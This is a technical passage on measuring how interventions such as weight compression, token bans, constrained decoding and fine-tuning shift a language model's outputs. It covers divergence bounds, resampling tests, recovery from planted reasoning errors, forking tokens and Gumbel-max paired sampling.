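The refund example had a bias of −0.21 on one token and none on the others, so the span was 0.21. At temperature 1, this limits TV to 0.052 and KL to 0.0055; the actual values were 0.05 and 0.0053. A bias with a span of 0.02 at each of 300 positions adds at most 0.015 nats of KL in total, so it cannot change the probability of any answer by more than 8.7 percentage points, whatever the model or prompt. Halving the temperature quadruples the KL limit and doubles the limit on the change in an answer's probability.

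These limits weaken as texts get longer. *VeriCache* points out that if the average KL per token stays above some minimum, the total grows at least in proportion to length. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit once the total reaches 2 nats, which happens after 20,000 tokens at an average of 0.0001 nats per token. A model that reasons at length before answering can write that much for one question. Past 2 nats, the answer may or may not have changed, so the tester has to measure it.

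Averages over all prompts can hide rare effects here too. If a safeguard adds 5 nats to the answers for 0.03% of prompts and leaves the rest unchanged, the average is 0.0015 nats. That limits the average shift in any answer to 2.7 percentage points. But the few affected users could get completely different answers, so the targeted prompts need a separate limit.

### Identical text is a much stricter test

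Two systems can give almost the same mix of answers and still rarely write the same text. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the smallest chance, over all ways of pairing their draws, that the paired draws differ. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) gives the example of a TV of 0.01, at which samples can be paired so that they are identical 99% of the time.

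If a tester pairs the systems' choices in this way at every step, and TV is 0.005 each time, the two texts agree at any one step with probability 0.995. About 22% of the pairs agree at all 300 steps (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22).

The intervention that raised a token from 50% to 50.5% has exactly this TV at every step, yet it cannot change the probability of any answer by more than 6.9 percentage points. Pairing whole texts instead of single steps could therefore make about 93% of the pairs identical. Stepwise pairing produces far fewer identical pairs because two texts stay different after one mismatch, even when each is about as likely under the other system. Generating paired answers with shared random numbers has the same problem, and a tester who counted the 78% of texts that differ as changed answers would greatly exaggerate the effect.

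### Thresholds in decoding

Under greedy decoding, small shifts in probability usually don't change which token is chosen. The most likely token can change only if TV is at least half the margin, which is the difference in probability between the top two tokens. Felicio proves this by noting that the top token's loss in probability and the new token's gain must add up to at least the margin, and neither can exceed TV. In the refund example, the margin between lookup and escalation was 0.44, so no shift with a TV below 0.22 could change the choice. With top tokens at 0.41 and 0.40, a TV of 0.005 is enough to produce a tie.

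A shift that large need not change the model's choice. *ProvenAI* (2026), which compares a model's greedy answers with and without a piece of its context, makes this point about KL with an example in which KL is 0.092 nats and the greedy token stays the same. A changed greedy answer does imply a sizeable shift somewhere if the model was confident. If the model gave its first choice a probability of at least 95%, a different choice requires a TV of at least 0.45 and a KL of at least 0.4 nats.

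With greedy decoding, teacher forcing can also determine whether the changed system would give the same answer as the baseline. If the changed system's top token matches the baseline's greedy answer at every position, including the end marker, it will generate the same answer on its own. Otherwise, the two answers will first differ at the first mismatch.

This works only if the tester runs both systems on the same software. Wu and Xu ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in nine configurations on 500 questions. Processing a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the greedy token for 1.0% of prompts. Switching between two implementations of attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, changed it for 8.0% with 16-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, the two implementations agreed to within 0.0001 in every logit. Most of the changes occurred where the top two tokens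 had been nearly tied.

Truncation can enlarge a shift in token probabilities that crosses its threshold. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.91, 0.05 and 0.04, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only the first, because it reaches 0.9 alone. If an intervention changes the probabilities to 0.89, 0.07 and 0.04, the first token falls short, so the sampler also keeps the second and rescales. The second token's chance of being sampled rises from zero to 0.07 / 0.96 ≈ 7.3%. The total variation distance (TV) between the original and changed distributions is 0.02 before truncation and 0.073 after it.

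A shift from 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 to 0.91, 0.05 and 0.04 has twice the TV but no effect, since the sampler keeps only the first token in both cases. Top-k sampling has a similar cutoff at rank k. With k = 3, if the third and fourth tokens have probabilities of 5.1% and 5.0%, a shift of 0.1 percentage points can change which one the sampler keeps.

KL limits often fail here because truncation can let the changed system sample a token that the baseline never samples, which makes the KL from the changed system to the baseline infinite. TV and the exact formula still work if the tester applies them to the distributions after truncation.

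### Banning a token and discarding texts that contain it

A provider can keep a word out of its answers in two ways that sound equivalent. It can set the word's probability to zero at every step, or it can let the model write freely and discard any text that contains the word. The second method produces the conditional distribution of the model's texts, given that the word is absent.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant opens half its replies by comparing products and half by describing a single one. It names a rival brand, which the shop has banned, in 90% of the comparisons and in none of the single-product replies. Blocking the name token by token as the assistant writes doesn't change how replies open, so 50% are still comparisons. Discarding finished drafts that contain the name leaves 5 comparisons and 50 single-product replies out of every 100 drafts, so comparisons make up 5/55, or about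 9%, of the replies users see.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains the difference. To reproduce the conditional distribution token by token, the system must multiply each token's probability by the model's chance of finishing with an allowed text after that token. A ban only checks whether the token itself is allowed. In the shop example, the chance of finishing with an allowed text is 10% after the comparison opening and 100% after the other, so the multiplication turns 50:50 into 5:50.

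Much of the research on this comes from constrained decoding, which forces a model's output into a fixed format such as valid computer code. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The rules allow only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so each of these 17 strings should have a probability of 1/17. But the model starts with 0 half the time, and the rules then force it to finish with 00000, so that string has a probability of 1/2.

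*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives a formula for the size of this distortion. A text's new probability is its original probability divided by the product, over all steps, of the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens. Comparisons without the rival's name originally made up 5% of the shop's replies, and the allowed tokens had a total probability of 10% at the critical step, so the ban raises the share of these comparisons to 0.05 / 0.1 = 50%.

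By the same arithmetic, a ban never makes any particular allowed text less likely. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) uses this to work out when a format rule helps a model give a correct answer. If the model would have left out a required bracket 20% of the time, a correct text with a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If the model already followed the format, nothing changes. The improvement applies to one exact text, though, and a whole answer, such as "recommends the rival", can still become less likely if most of the texts that give it contain a banned word.

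The usual measures don't show which rule changes the kinds of answers users receive. In the shop example, TV between whole texts is 0.45 under both rules. KL from the changed system to the baseline is 1.15 nats for the ban and 0.60 for discarding. Discarding has the smaller KL, but it cuts the share of comparisons by 41 percentage points, while the ban leaves that share unchanged.

Discarding is the natural choice for a provider that wants to preserve the relative probabilities of the allowed texts. *AdapTrack* (2025) has this goal, so an allowed text that was twice as likely as another should stay twice as likely. The simplest method is to generate answers until one passes, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes how inefficient that can be and reviews ways to approximate the result, including one that uses earlier samples to identify which openings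 lead to invalid text. Providers may not realise which rule their system follows. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that a common way of speeding up constrained output, in which a draft model proposes tokens for the main model to check, also follows the stepwise rule.

Real bans are more complicated than the example because a word can consist of several tokens. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had models describe things without using certain words. Its first method banned any token that was the beginning of a forbidden word's stem, or that began with the stem, and this sometimes blocked harmless words too. Its second method waited until the model had written a complete forbidden word, then went back to the word's first token, banned that token at that position and let the model continue. This blocks fewer harmless words, but it is still a stepwise rule because everything before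 the forbidden word stays the same.

A tester should therefore find out what a filter does after it detects something. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) similarly distinguishes a mask, which guarantees what the decoder can emit, from fine-tuning or prompting, which changes only how likely an output is. The mask doesn't guarantee that the text makes sense or answers the question.

### How many tokens change in practice

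Felicio measured how often shifts in next-token distributions change the most likely token. The study compared 19 open models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, with 802 altered copies. Felicio made the copies in nine ways, including storing weights with fewer bits, setting some weights to zero, removing layers and adding random noise. Felicio then ran each copy and its original on the same text and recorded TV, KL and the share of positions at which their top tokens differed.

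Token flips per unit of TV had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. If the average TV is 0.02, about 2% of positions have a new top token. The ratio of flips to TV rose from about 1.00 on school maths solutions to 1.21 on ordinary prose.

The mathematics does not require a ratio near one. The half-margin rule held at all 2.76 million flips Felicio checked, but the median copy produced only 16% of the flips that the resulting bound allowed. Felicio attributes the ratio to compression moving logits much as random noise would. A simulation that added random noise to the original models' logits predicted the ratios with an average error of 4.2%. Compared with the simplest case, near-ties are especially common, which produces more flips, but some of the TV involves tokens that are never close to the top, which produces fewer. These two effects roughly offset each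 other.

KL predicts flips well only when the model and the text stay the same. A small change of size ε in the logits moves the margin between two tokens in proportion to ε, but KL in proportion to ε². Flips therefore grow with the square root of KL, but reports usually average KL over tokens before taking the root.

Two texts of 100 tokens can have the same average KL, 0.01 nats, but different numbers of flips. If every token in the first text has a KL of 0.01, the average square root is 0.1. If one token in the second has a KL of 1 and the rest have zero, the average square root is 0.01, so the first text would have roughly ten times as many flips. Maths solutions are more like the second text, because the model is nearly certain of most tokens and the divergence is concentrated in a few. In prose, the uncertainty is more spread out.

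The number of flips for a given √KL varied more than fourfold across models and texts. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the two copies came from different models and texts, ranking them by KL gave the wrong order in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for TV. For copies of one model on the same text, ranking by KL gave the wrong order in only 0.2% of pairs. KL can also exaggerate an improvement. Models that Google had trained to tolerate 4-bit storage had 29–57% of the KL of ordinary models stored in 4 bits, but 55–77% of the flips.

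Felicio registered predictions and then tested the pattern on new data. On computer code, the ratio of flips to TV stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models, inside the registered range of 0.76 to 1.29, which was wide enough to make passing easy. Three predictions about KL failed for at least half of the models. On three models from outside the original study, 37 of 38 copies that were compressed with real deployment software or released already compressed had ratios in the expected band. But Mistral-Nemo's ratio fell to 0.91 on code. When Felicio used flips on one kind of text to predict flips on another, the median error was 9.5–15.6% with TV and 34–53% with KL. Mistral-Nemo missed the registered target of 10%.

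The result applies directly to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. In a standard serving program, TV predicted the share of accepted tokens with average errors of 1.1–2.4% under greedy decoding.

Felicio used teacher forcing on greedy answers or natural text, so the figures don't cover free generation, and a tester can't use them in the chain rule to bound the change in whole answers. The flip rate also didn't predict accuracy. For Gemma-3-4B on maths problems, two methods of setting weights to zero produced the same KL of 0.10 nats and nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points while the other raised it by 4.8.

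Felicio did not test fine-tuning, and there is reason to expect it to behave differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared the log-probabilities a model assigned to the same maths solutions before and after reinforcement learning. The 10% of tokens where the original model's predictions were least certain accounted for 70.3% of the total change in log-probability, and the least certain 5% accounted for 49.9%. An average over all tokens would understate such a change at the positions where it was largest.

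Random noise raises and lowers token probabilities regardless of which answers the tokens lead to, so its contributions to any one answer in the exact formula tend to cancel. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of tokens because they lead to rewarded answers, so its contributions should mostly have the same sign. At equal TV, fine-tuning could therefore change the probability of the rewarded answer much more than compression would, and a tester can't use the 1.05 ratio to rule that out.

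## Testing whether later text corrects or enlarges a change

A tester can estimate how often the baseline system reaches a given answer after each possible token by replacing a token in an answer and having the system write the rest many times. The next-token distribution alone doesn't show this. If the final answers occur in the same proportions as they did without the replacement, the later text has corrected the change. If the proportions shift a lot, the later text has enlarged it.

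### Replacing one token and resampling the rest

1. Generate an answer with the baseline system and save the next-token distribution at each position.
2. Choose a position and cut the answer off just before it.
3. Add a different token that the model might plausibly have written there, and sample many continuations with the product's usual decoding settings.
4. Sample the same number of continuations with the original token left in place.
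5. Sort both sets of final answers by the criterion fixed beforehand, and compare the proportions.

Comparing the new answers with the one testers started from can't replace step 4, because that answer is a single draw and the baseline might often have finished the same text differently.

Suppose a customer wants a refund for headphones that have stopped working. The shop's assistant replies, "Thanks for writing. The headphones look faulty, so we can refund you." The tester tries two replacements and generates 200 continuations of each version of the text.

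| Replacement | Refunds with the original token | Refunds with the new token | Difference, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks" becomes "Hello" | 104 of 200 (52%) | 101 of 200 (50.5%) | −1.5 points (± 9.8) |
| "faulty" becomes "worn" | 156 of 200 (78%) | 62 of 200 (31%) | −47 points (± 8.6) |

Changing "faulty" to "worn" clearly changes the decision. The new greeting may have no effect, but 200 continuations are too few to rule out a fall of 11 points. With 30 continuations of each version, the margin of error for the greeting's effect would be about 25 points either way.

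To isolate the effect of the token, the tester should use the baseline to generate the continuations. If the changed system generates them, the result also includes any later effects of the intervention, as when a ban applies at every step.

Testers should also run the procedure without replacing anything. When a model continues its own randomly sampled text, it produces another ordinary sample, so accuracy over many starting answers should match the baseline. If it doesn't, something in the setup is wrong, such as the temperature or the prompt's formatting. The starting answers must also be a fair sample. If the tester keeps only correct ones, accuracy will fall on resampling even when nothing has changed, because the model got some of them right by luck.

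### Recovery from disturbed text

Researchers once expected a language model's small errors to build up as its answer grew, because the model learns by predicting the next token of text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text. This supposed problem is called exposure bias.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, looked for exposure bias in small models trained on Wikipedia. They gave a model openings of 20 to 60 tokens, either from real articles or from its own output, and scored what it wrote next. Real openings improved the scores by only about 1%, and the gap didn't grow with longer openings. Replacing 30% of the tokens in a real opening with random ones lowered quality by about 10%. Shuffling the words also lowered quality, but it recovered as the model wrote more.

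The scores measured how well the text read, so its content could change even if the scores did not. In one example, the model continued a real passage about an air force officer by making him captain of a squadron, but after a shuffled version of the passage, it wrote that another officer had replaced him.

To see whether answers recover, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in maths solutions. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A different model then altered that text, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division, and the first model carried on as if the error were its own. These are the results for four of the models on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems:

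| Model | Accuracy without an error | Accuracy after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |

Every model corrected some errors, but the models other than R1 lost an average of 61.6 points, so for most of them one planted error usually spoiled the answer. Silver and colleagues still describe the self-correction as robust. R1 and QwQ, which recovered best, are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

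In one successful correction, the planted text put overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate. Llama 3.3 70B first used that figure, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and redid the calculation. It could correct the error because the prompt still contained the right number. The style of the text also mattered. When QwQ continued an altered opening that another model had written, it scored only 24.0%.

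### Disturbing a chain of thought

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran a much larger test on nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had answered correctly. They cut each model's own chain of thought about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through and made one of seven changes:

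| Kind of change | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Harmless | Added a step by another model, or paraphrased the whole chain so far |
| Irrelevant | Inserted random characters, or a paragraph from Wikipedia |
| Misleading | Added a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the start of a chain on an unrelated topic |

The model then wrote eight continuations from each altered chain. The researchers counted a problem as recovered if at least five of the eight reached the right answer. By that standard, most models recovered almost every time. The two strongest kept more than 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. But each user gets only one answer, so up to three users in eight could still get a wrong answer to a problem counted as recovered.

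Larger models generally recovered better. In a further test, the researchers altered chains at the 30% mark and sometimes had a different model finish them. The figures are the percentages of problems recovered:

| Model that wrote the opening | 1.5B model continues | 8B model continues | 32B model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model | 65.3 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| 8B model | 67.5 | 94.0 | 98.4 |
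| 32B model | 67.1 | 93.8 | 99.3 |

Recovery depended mostly on the model that continued the text. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered nearly all of the smallest model's chains, while the smallest model gained only about two points when it started from the largest model's work.

Changes near the start of the chain did more harm than later ones. One likely reason is that a chain 90% complete often already contains most of the solution, so the model can return to that work after an odd paragraph.

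Recovery also took more text. Not counting the inserted text itself, adding a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by an average of 218–239%, depending on where it was added. Two models whose reasoning grew by more than 600% raised that average, while three others had increases of 53–57%. One of the two, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much even after a harmless extra step. Interrupting and restarting that model may therefore have caused much of the increase, which a tester could check by restarting it with nothing changed. The extra length can also affect users, because a product with a length limit may cut the answer off before the model has recovered.

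### Whether expressions of doubt cause recovery

After a change to their reasoning, the models often wrote something like "wait" or "let me check". In unchanged reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. That share jumped after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed expressions of doubt from the earlier text, and the models continued in the same confident tone, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it kept the meaning. Changing only the tone of a model's reasoning can therefore change its answers.

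This doesn't prove that doubt causes recovery, because paraphrasing changes other features of the text too. A more direct test added "Wait" straight after each disturbance in the logic problems. This raised the share of problems recovered by 20.5 points when the disturbance was the start of an unrelated chain at the 10% mark, but by only 0.9 points when it was a wrong step at the same point.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) suppressed 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however" and "check", by lowering their logits throughout the reasoning. On three sets of competition maths problems, three models wrote 13–31% less, and their accuracy changes ranged from a loss of about two points to a gain of six. On four tests with images, two other models lost 0.1 to 7.25 points of accuracy across all eight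 comparisons.

The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that a similar ban lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 74.1% and average length from 1,272 to 1,040 tokens. Skipping the reasoning lowered accuracy to 68.9%.

Gains and losses may have cancelled out in these totals too. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems that each model attempted five times, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 73.33% to 71.33%. That is a net loss of three correct answers in 150 attempts, but dozens of answers could have changed in both directions.

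Accuracy held up partly because banning the words didn't stop the checking. In one example that Wang and colleagues examined, Qwen3-32B still found and discarded a false solution to an equation, but used less text to do it. A filter that removes the words a model uses for some behaviour may leave the behaviour in place.

### The same correctness with different text

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* tests changes to the first token rather than planted errors. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 absorbed these changes, but the version without instruction tuning did not. In the same test on nine pairings of an instruction-tuned model with a set of maths problems, starting with the twentieth most likely token instead of the first lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 6.3 points. The largest drop was in Qwen3.6-27B, a recent model, which fell from 96.4% to 90.1%.

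Three smaller models were each run on two tests, and each lost more accuracy on the test that was harder for it. Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.3 points on GSM8K, where it normally got 88% right, and 5.7 points on a set where it normally got only 31% right. A model's results on easy problems may therefore overstate how well it recovers on hard ones.

The researchers also removed the first token from each solution and compared the meaning of the rest. Solutions that began with the twentieth most likely token varied more in meaning than ordinary ones. A tester who checked only correctness would see little effect, even though a student might get a different explanation.

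### Forking tokens

Replacing some tokens, called forking tokens, substantially changes which final answer is likely. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, searched for them in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. At each position of a greedy answer, they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten. They sampled 30 continuations for each alternative and used a second model to extract the final answers. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens, so they tested only about 30 questions on most tasks.

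One question depended on identifying an actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then the model wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. When the model wrote "Robin" there instead, the final answers were completely different.

Other forks occurred at tokens that looked trivial. In one maths problem, the most likely answer was 3,528 dollars if the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and 504 dollars if it wrote "by" instead. Both were wrong (the correct answer was 21), so a tester who recorded only whether answers were right or wrong would have missed the change.

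The researchers found at least one fork in 27% of GSM8K problems, 43% of MMLU exam questions, 63% of puzzles about joining the last letters of names, and none of the puzzles about flipping coins. These shares are rough because they tested so few questions.

They also estimated the chance that random sampling produces a whole answer without picking a token that would sharply shift the outcome. The average was only 13–33%, depending on the task, but this may be too low. The researchers weighted each continuation by its probability, even though random sampling already produces likely continuations more often. A few continuations can then dominate an estimate based on 30 of them, and chance differences can look like sharp shifts in the outcome. A tester should count each sampled continuation once.

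*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found that much of the apparent volatility in such small samples is noise. It tested two 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions, usually with 200 continuations per alternative token, and with 1,000 for a few questions. With so many samples, the mix of final answers changed smoothly along the text except at a few sharp forks. Noise fell with the square root of the number of continuations, so halving the noise takes four times as many.

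Their more efficient method first looks for sharp changes, then combines the counts from neighbouring positions between them. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, it was as accurate as using 3.3 times as many continuations without the method. Overall, it cut the computation to about an eighth with a small loss of accuracy. It didn't help at the largest forks, where the raw counts were slightly better. Testing positions further apart also blurred the forks, raising the average error in total variation (TV) near them from 0.067 at every fourth token to 0.159 at every sixteenth. A tester can therefore sample less between forks but needs to sample densely around them.

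*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) provides only weak evidence that late changes are especially harmful. The researchers cut off answers by an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model at the 25th and 200th tokens and let the model finish them again. Accuracy fell sharply, and they concluded that the model had committed to a line of reasoning. But they didn't replace any tokens, so the new answers should have been just as accurate on average if the starting answers were a fair sample and the settings were the same. Some other difference in the setup more likely caused the drop.

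Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that models usually have fewer plausible next tokens as an answer goes on. When they replaced the earlier text with random tokens, the number of plausible next tokens rose, then fell again as the model continued. Forcing a very unlikely token into an answer might have the same effect, which is a reason to use replacements the model could plausibly have written.

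### Errors that models leave in their own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In one example, the model corrected "1 + 1 = 3" when it appeared in the user's message, but when its own reply began with the error, it ended the reply there.

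Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Across 14 models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. If a model with that blind spot reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, it would reach it only about 28% of the time after the same error in its own text. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the 14 models' average blind spot by 89.3%, so they could have corrected many of the errors they left alone.

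Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In most of the ordinary fine-tuning datasets Tsui studied, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets of model-written reasoning, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

An intervention can change how well a model recovers from errors as well as which tokens it writes. If fine-tuning made a model less likely to correct itself, the baseline could correct an error that the fine-tuned model would leave uncorrected. Testing only the baseline's continuations could then make the error look harmless. The tester should have each system continue the same altered text.

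Planted errors may also be easier to correct than the ones models make themselves. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. These were hard cases, since the models had already missed them once, but uncorrected errors are the ones that reach users. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may have been unusually easy to spot.

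### Advice, opinions and refusals

Most of the evidence for recovery comes from questions with one correct answer. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so a disturbance could lower accuracy but not raise it. The prompt also contains facts the model can check its work against, as with the overtime rate.

Advice often has no such check. Suppose a customer asks whether to repair an old pair of headphones or buy new ones. Whether the reply starts with "I'd repair them" or "I'd buy new ones", the model can go on to give good reasons for that choice. Neither opening is an error, so there may be nothing in the prompt to lead the model to change its recommendation.

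The closest evidence comes from the story-writing task that Bigelow and colleagues gave GPT-3.5. They found forks in only 7% of the stories, fewer than in most of their other tasks. But each story had to end with one of two supplied sentences, and they recorded only which one the model chose, so the plot could have changed completely without counting as a fork. Silver and colleagues suggest using their method to test whether a model returns to acceptable behaviour after an inserted passage of bad behaviour, but they report results only for maths.

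In the experiments on Wikipedia text and first tokens, quality or correctness recovered but the content changed. The same may well happen with advice, where a changed reply could be as fluent and sensible as the original but recommend something else. This is a reasonable guess from studies of other tasks, so a tester should measure it on the product's own prompts.

For questions like this, recovery has to mean returning to the baseline's usual mix of answers. If 60% of baseline answers recommend repair, and 58% do after a replacement, the later text has probably corrected the change. If the share rises to 90%, the later text has enlarged the change, even though repair is the most common recommendation in both cases.

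Refusals may fall somewhere in between, because the request stays in the prompt and can still lead a trained model to decline. A tester can test this by replacing the opening of a refusal with the opening of a helpful answer, and vice versa. The labels should separate full refusals from partial ones. Results in one direction may not hold in the other, since a model might return to refusing more easily than it returns to helping.

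### From a forced token to a small shift

A replacement test usually overstates an intervention's effect, because the test forces a token while most interventions only change its probability. By the exact formula above, moving two percentage points of probability from "faulty" to "worn" would lower the refund rate by only 0.02 × 47 ≈ 0.9 points among replies that reach that word.

By the same calculation, the first-token results look much less alarming. Forcing Qwen3.6-27B to start with its twentieth most likely token lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, but the model normally gives that token a probability of about four in a million. Even an intervention that raised that probability to 1%, by taking it from the most likely token, would lower accuracy by only about 0.06 points.

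Small shifts matter more at a fork where the competing tokens are both fairly likely. When GPT-3.5 was about to write a value for acceleration in one physics question, it assigned a probability of 54% to "9", the start of the wrong answer 9.8, and 29% to "8", which could begin the correct answer 8.9. Adding 0.2 to the logit of "8" would raise its probability to about 33%. If that digit settles the answer, the correct answer becomes about four percentage points more likely. The same bias on Qwen's unlikely opening would raise its probability from about 3.8 to 4.6 in a million.

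A tester with a limited budget should therefore focus on positions where the intervention moves a noticeable amount of probability between tokens that may lead to different answers. A ban needs separate treatment because it forces a replacement whenever the model would have written the banned token. Fine-tuning can shift probabilities at hundreds of positions and change how the model recovers from each shift, so the tester can't measure its whole effect by replacing one token at a time and needs to compare complete answers from the original and fine-tuned models.

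## Generating paired answers with the same randomness

An unchanged system often gives different answers to the same message. Suppose the shop's assistant grants a refund in 70% of its replies to a message about broken headphones. If a tester sends the message twice, the two replies will disagree about the refund 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. So if the baseline grants a refund and the changed system denies it, that difference alone doesn't show that the intervention had an effect.

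The noise floor is how much the baseline differs from itself. To measure it, the tester generates two baseline answers to every prompt with separate random draws, then compares them using the same criterion and judge as in the main comparison. The judge has to be the same because its false alarms raise both the noise floor and the difference measured in the main comparison.

Subtracting the noise floor from the measured disagreement can mislead. Suppose the baseline grants refunds 70% of the time and the changed system grants them 80% of the time. Their replies disagree in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of pairs, which is below the noise floor of 42% because the changed system is more consistent. The tester also needs the rate at which the changed system disagrees with itself, which is 32% here. For a yes-or-no decision on one prompt, the disagreement between the systems minus the average of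 their two self-disagreements equals the square of the difference in their rates: 0.38 − 0.37 = 0.01 = 0.10². A ten-point change in refunds therefore adds only one point of disagreement. The rest comes from random sampling, and a tester can remove much of it by giving both systems the same random numbers.

### The Gumbel-max trick

There are several ways to turn random numbers into a token. Most modern serving programs, including the widely used vLLM, use the Gumbel-max trick, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues note in *DiFR* (2025). It has four steps:

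1. Compute the logit of every candidate token.
2. Draw a separate noise value for each token from the Gumbel distribution, using −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the noise by the temperature and add it to the logit.
4. Write the token with the highest total.

Each token wins with exactly its softmax probability, so the method produces the same mix of answers as any other correct way of sampling.

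Suppose the baseline, at temperature 1, chooses between "faulty" with a logit of 0.41 and "worn" with a logit of 0. It writes "faulty" 60.1% of the time. An intervention lowers the logit of "faulty" to 0.20, which reduces that share to 55.0%. The table shows three draws of noise, each used for both systems.

| Noise for "faulty" | Noise for "worn" | Baseline totals | Baseline writes | Changed totals | Changed system writes |
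|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 0.09 | 1.44 and 0.09 | faulty | 1.23 and 0.09 | faulty |
| −0.19 | 1.50 | 0.22 and 1.50 | worn | 0.01 and 1.50 | worn |
| 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.78 and 0.67 | faulty | 0.57 and 0.67 | worn |

The word changes only when the noise for "worn" exceeds the noise for "faulty" by between 0.20 and 0.41. This happens in 5.1% of draws, which equals the fall in the probability of "faulty". With separate noise for each system, the two systems would choose different words in 49% of draws.

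With the Gumbel-max trick, a new token can replace the original only if the intervention multiplied the new token's probability by a larger factor than the original's. This property, called counterfactual stability, is why no draw turns "worn" into "faulty".

To generate paired answers, the tester gives both systems the same seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. The two systems must also share a vocabulary, as a model and its fine-tuned version usually do. In theory, if an intervention has no effect, the paired answers are identical and the noise floor drops to zero.

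### What the changed system would have written

Sometimes the tester has an old answer, such as a denial that drew a customer complaint, but not the random noise used to generate it. A new answer from the changed system would show what that system tends to write, but not what it would have written in place of the denial with the same noise. Researchers call the text it would have written a counterfactual.

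Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, showed how to generate a paired answer from an existing one. They run the baseline over the old answer to get the logits at each position. The token in the answer must have had the highest total of logit plus noise, so they draw a plausible total for that token, then draw lower totals for all the other tokens. Subtracting the logits leaves the noise. The changed system then writes its own answer using that noise, and they draw fresh noise if it writes past the end of the old answer.

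An old answer narrows down the noise that produced it but doesn't determine that noise exactly. In the example above, the changed system would certainly have written "worn" if the baseline did, but if the baseline wrote "faulty", the changed system would have written "faulty" 0.550 / 0.601 ≈ 91.5% of the time. A tester should therefore infer several sets of noise for each old answer and report how often the outcome changes.

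Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of five interventions on the 2019 model GPT2-XL and on Llama 3 8B. Two edited GPT2-XL's weights with MEMIT, a technique for changing facts a model has learned. One edit changed the location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and the other changed the home of koalas from Australia to New Zealand. Two more interventions steered the models' activations, one towards truthful answers and the other from text typical of men's biographies towards text typical of women's. The fifth was instruction tuning.

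For each intervention, the original model continued the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, writing up to 25 tokens. These sentences had little to do with the purpose of any intervention, so a perfectly targeted intervention would have changed almost none of the texts. The researchers compared each text with its counterfactual using edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, scaled for length. The MEMIT edits were the most precise, with the smallest distances, 10–15%.

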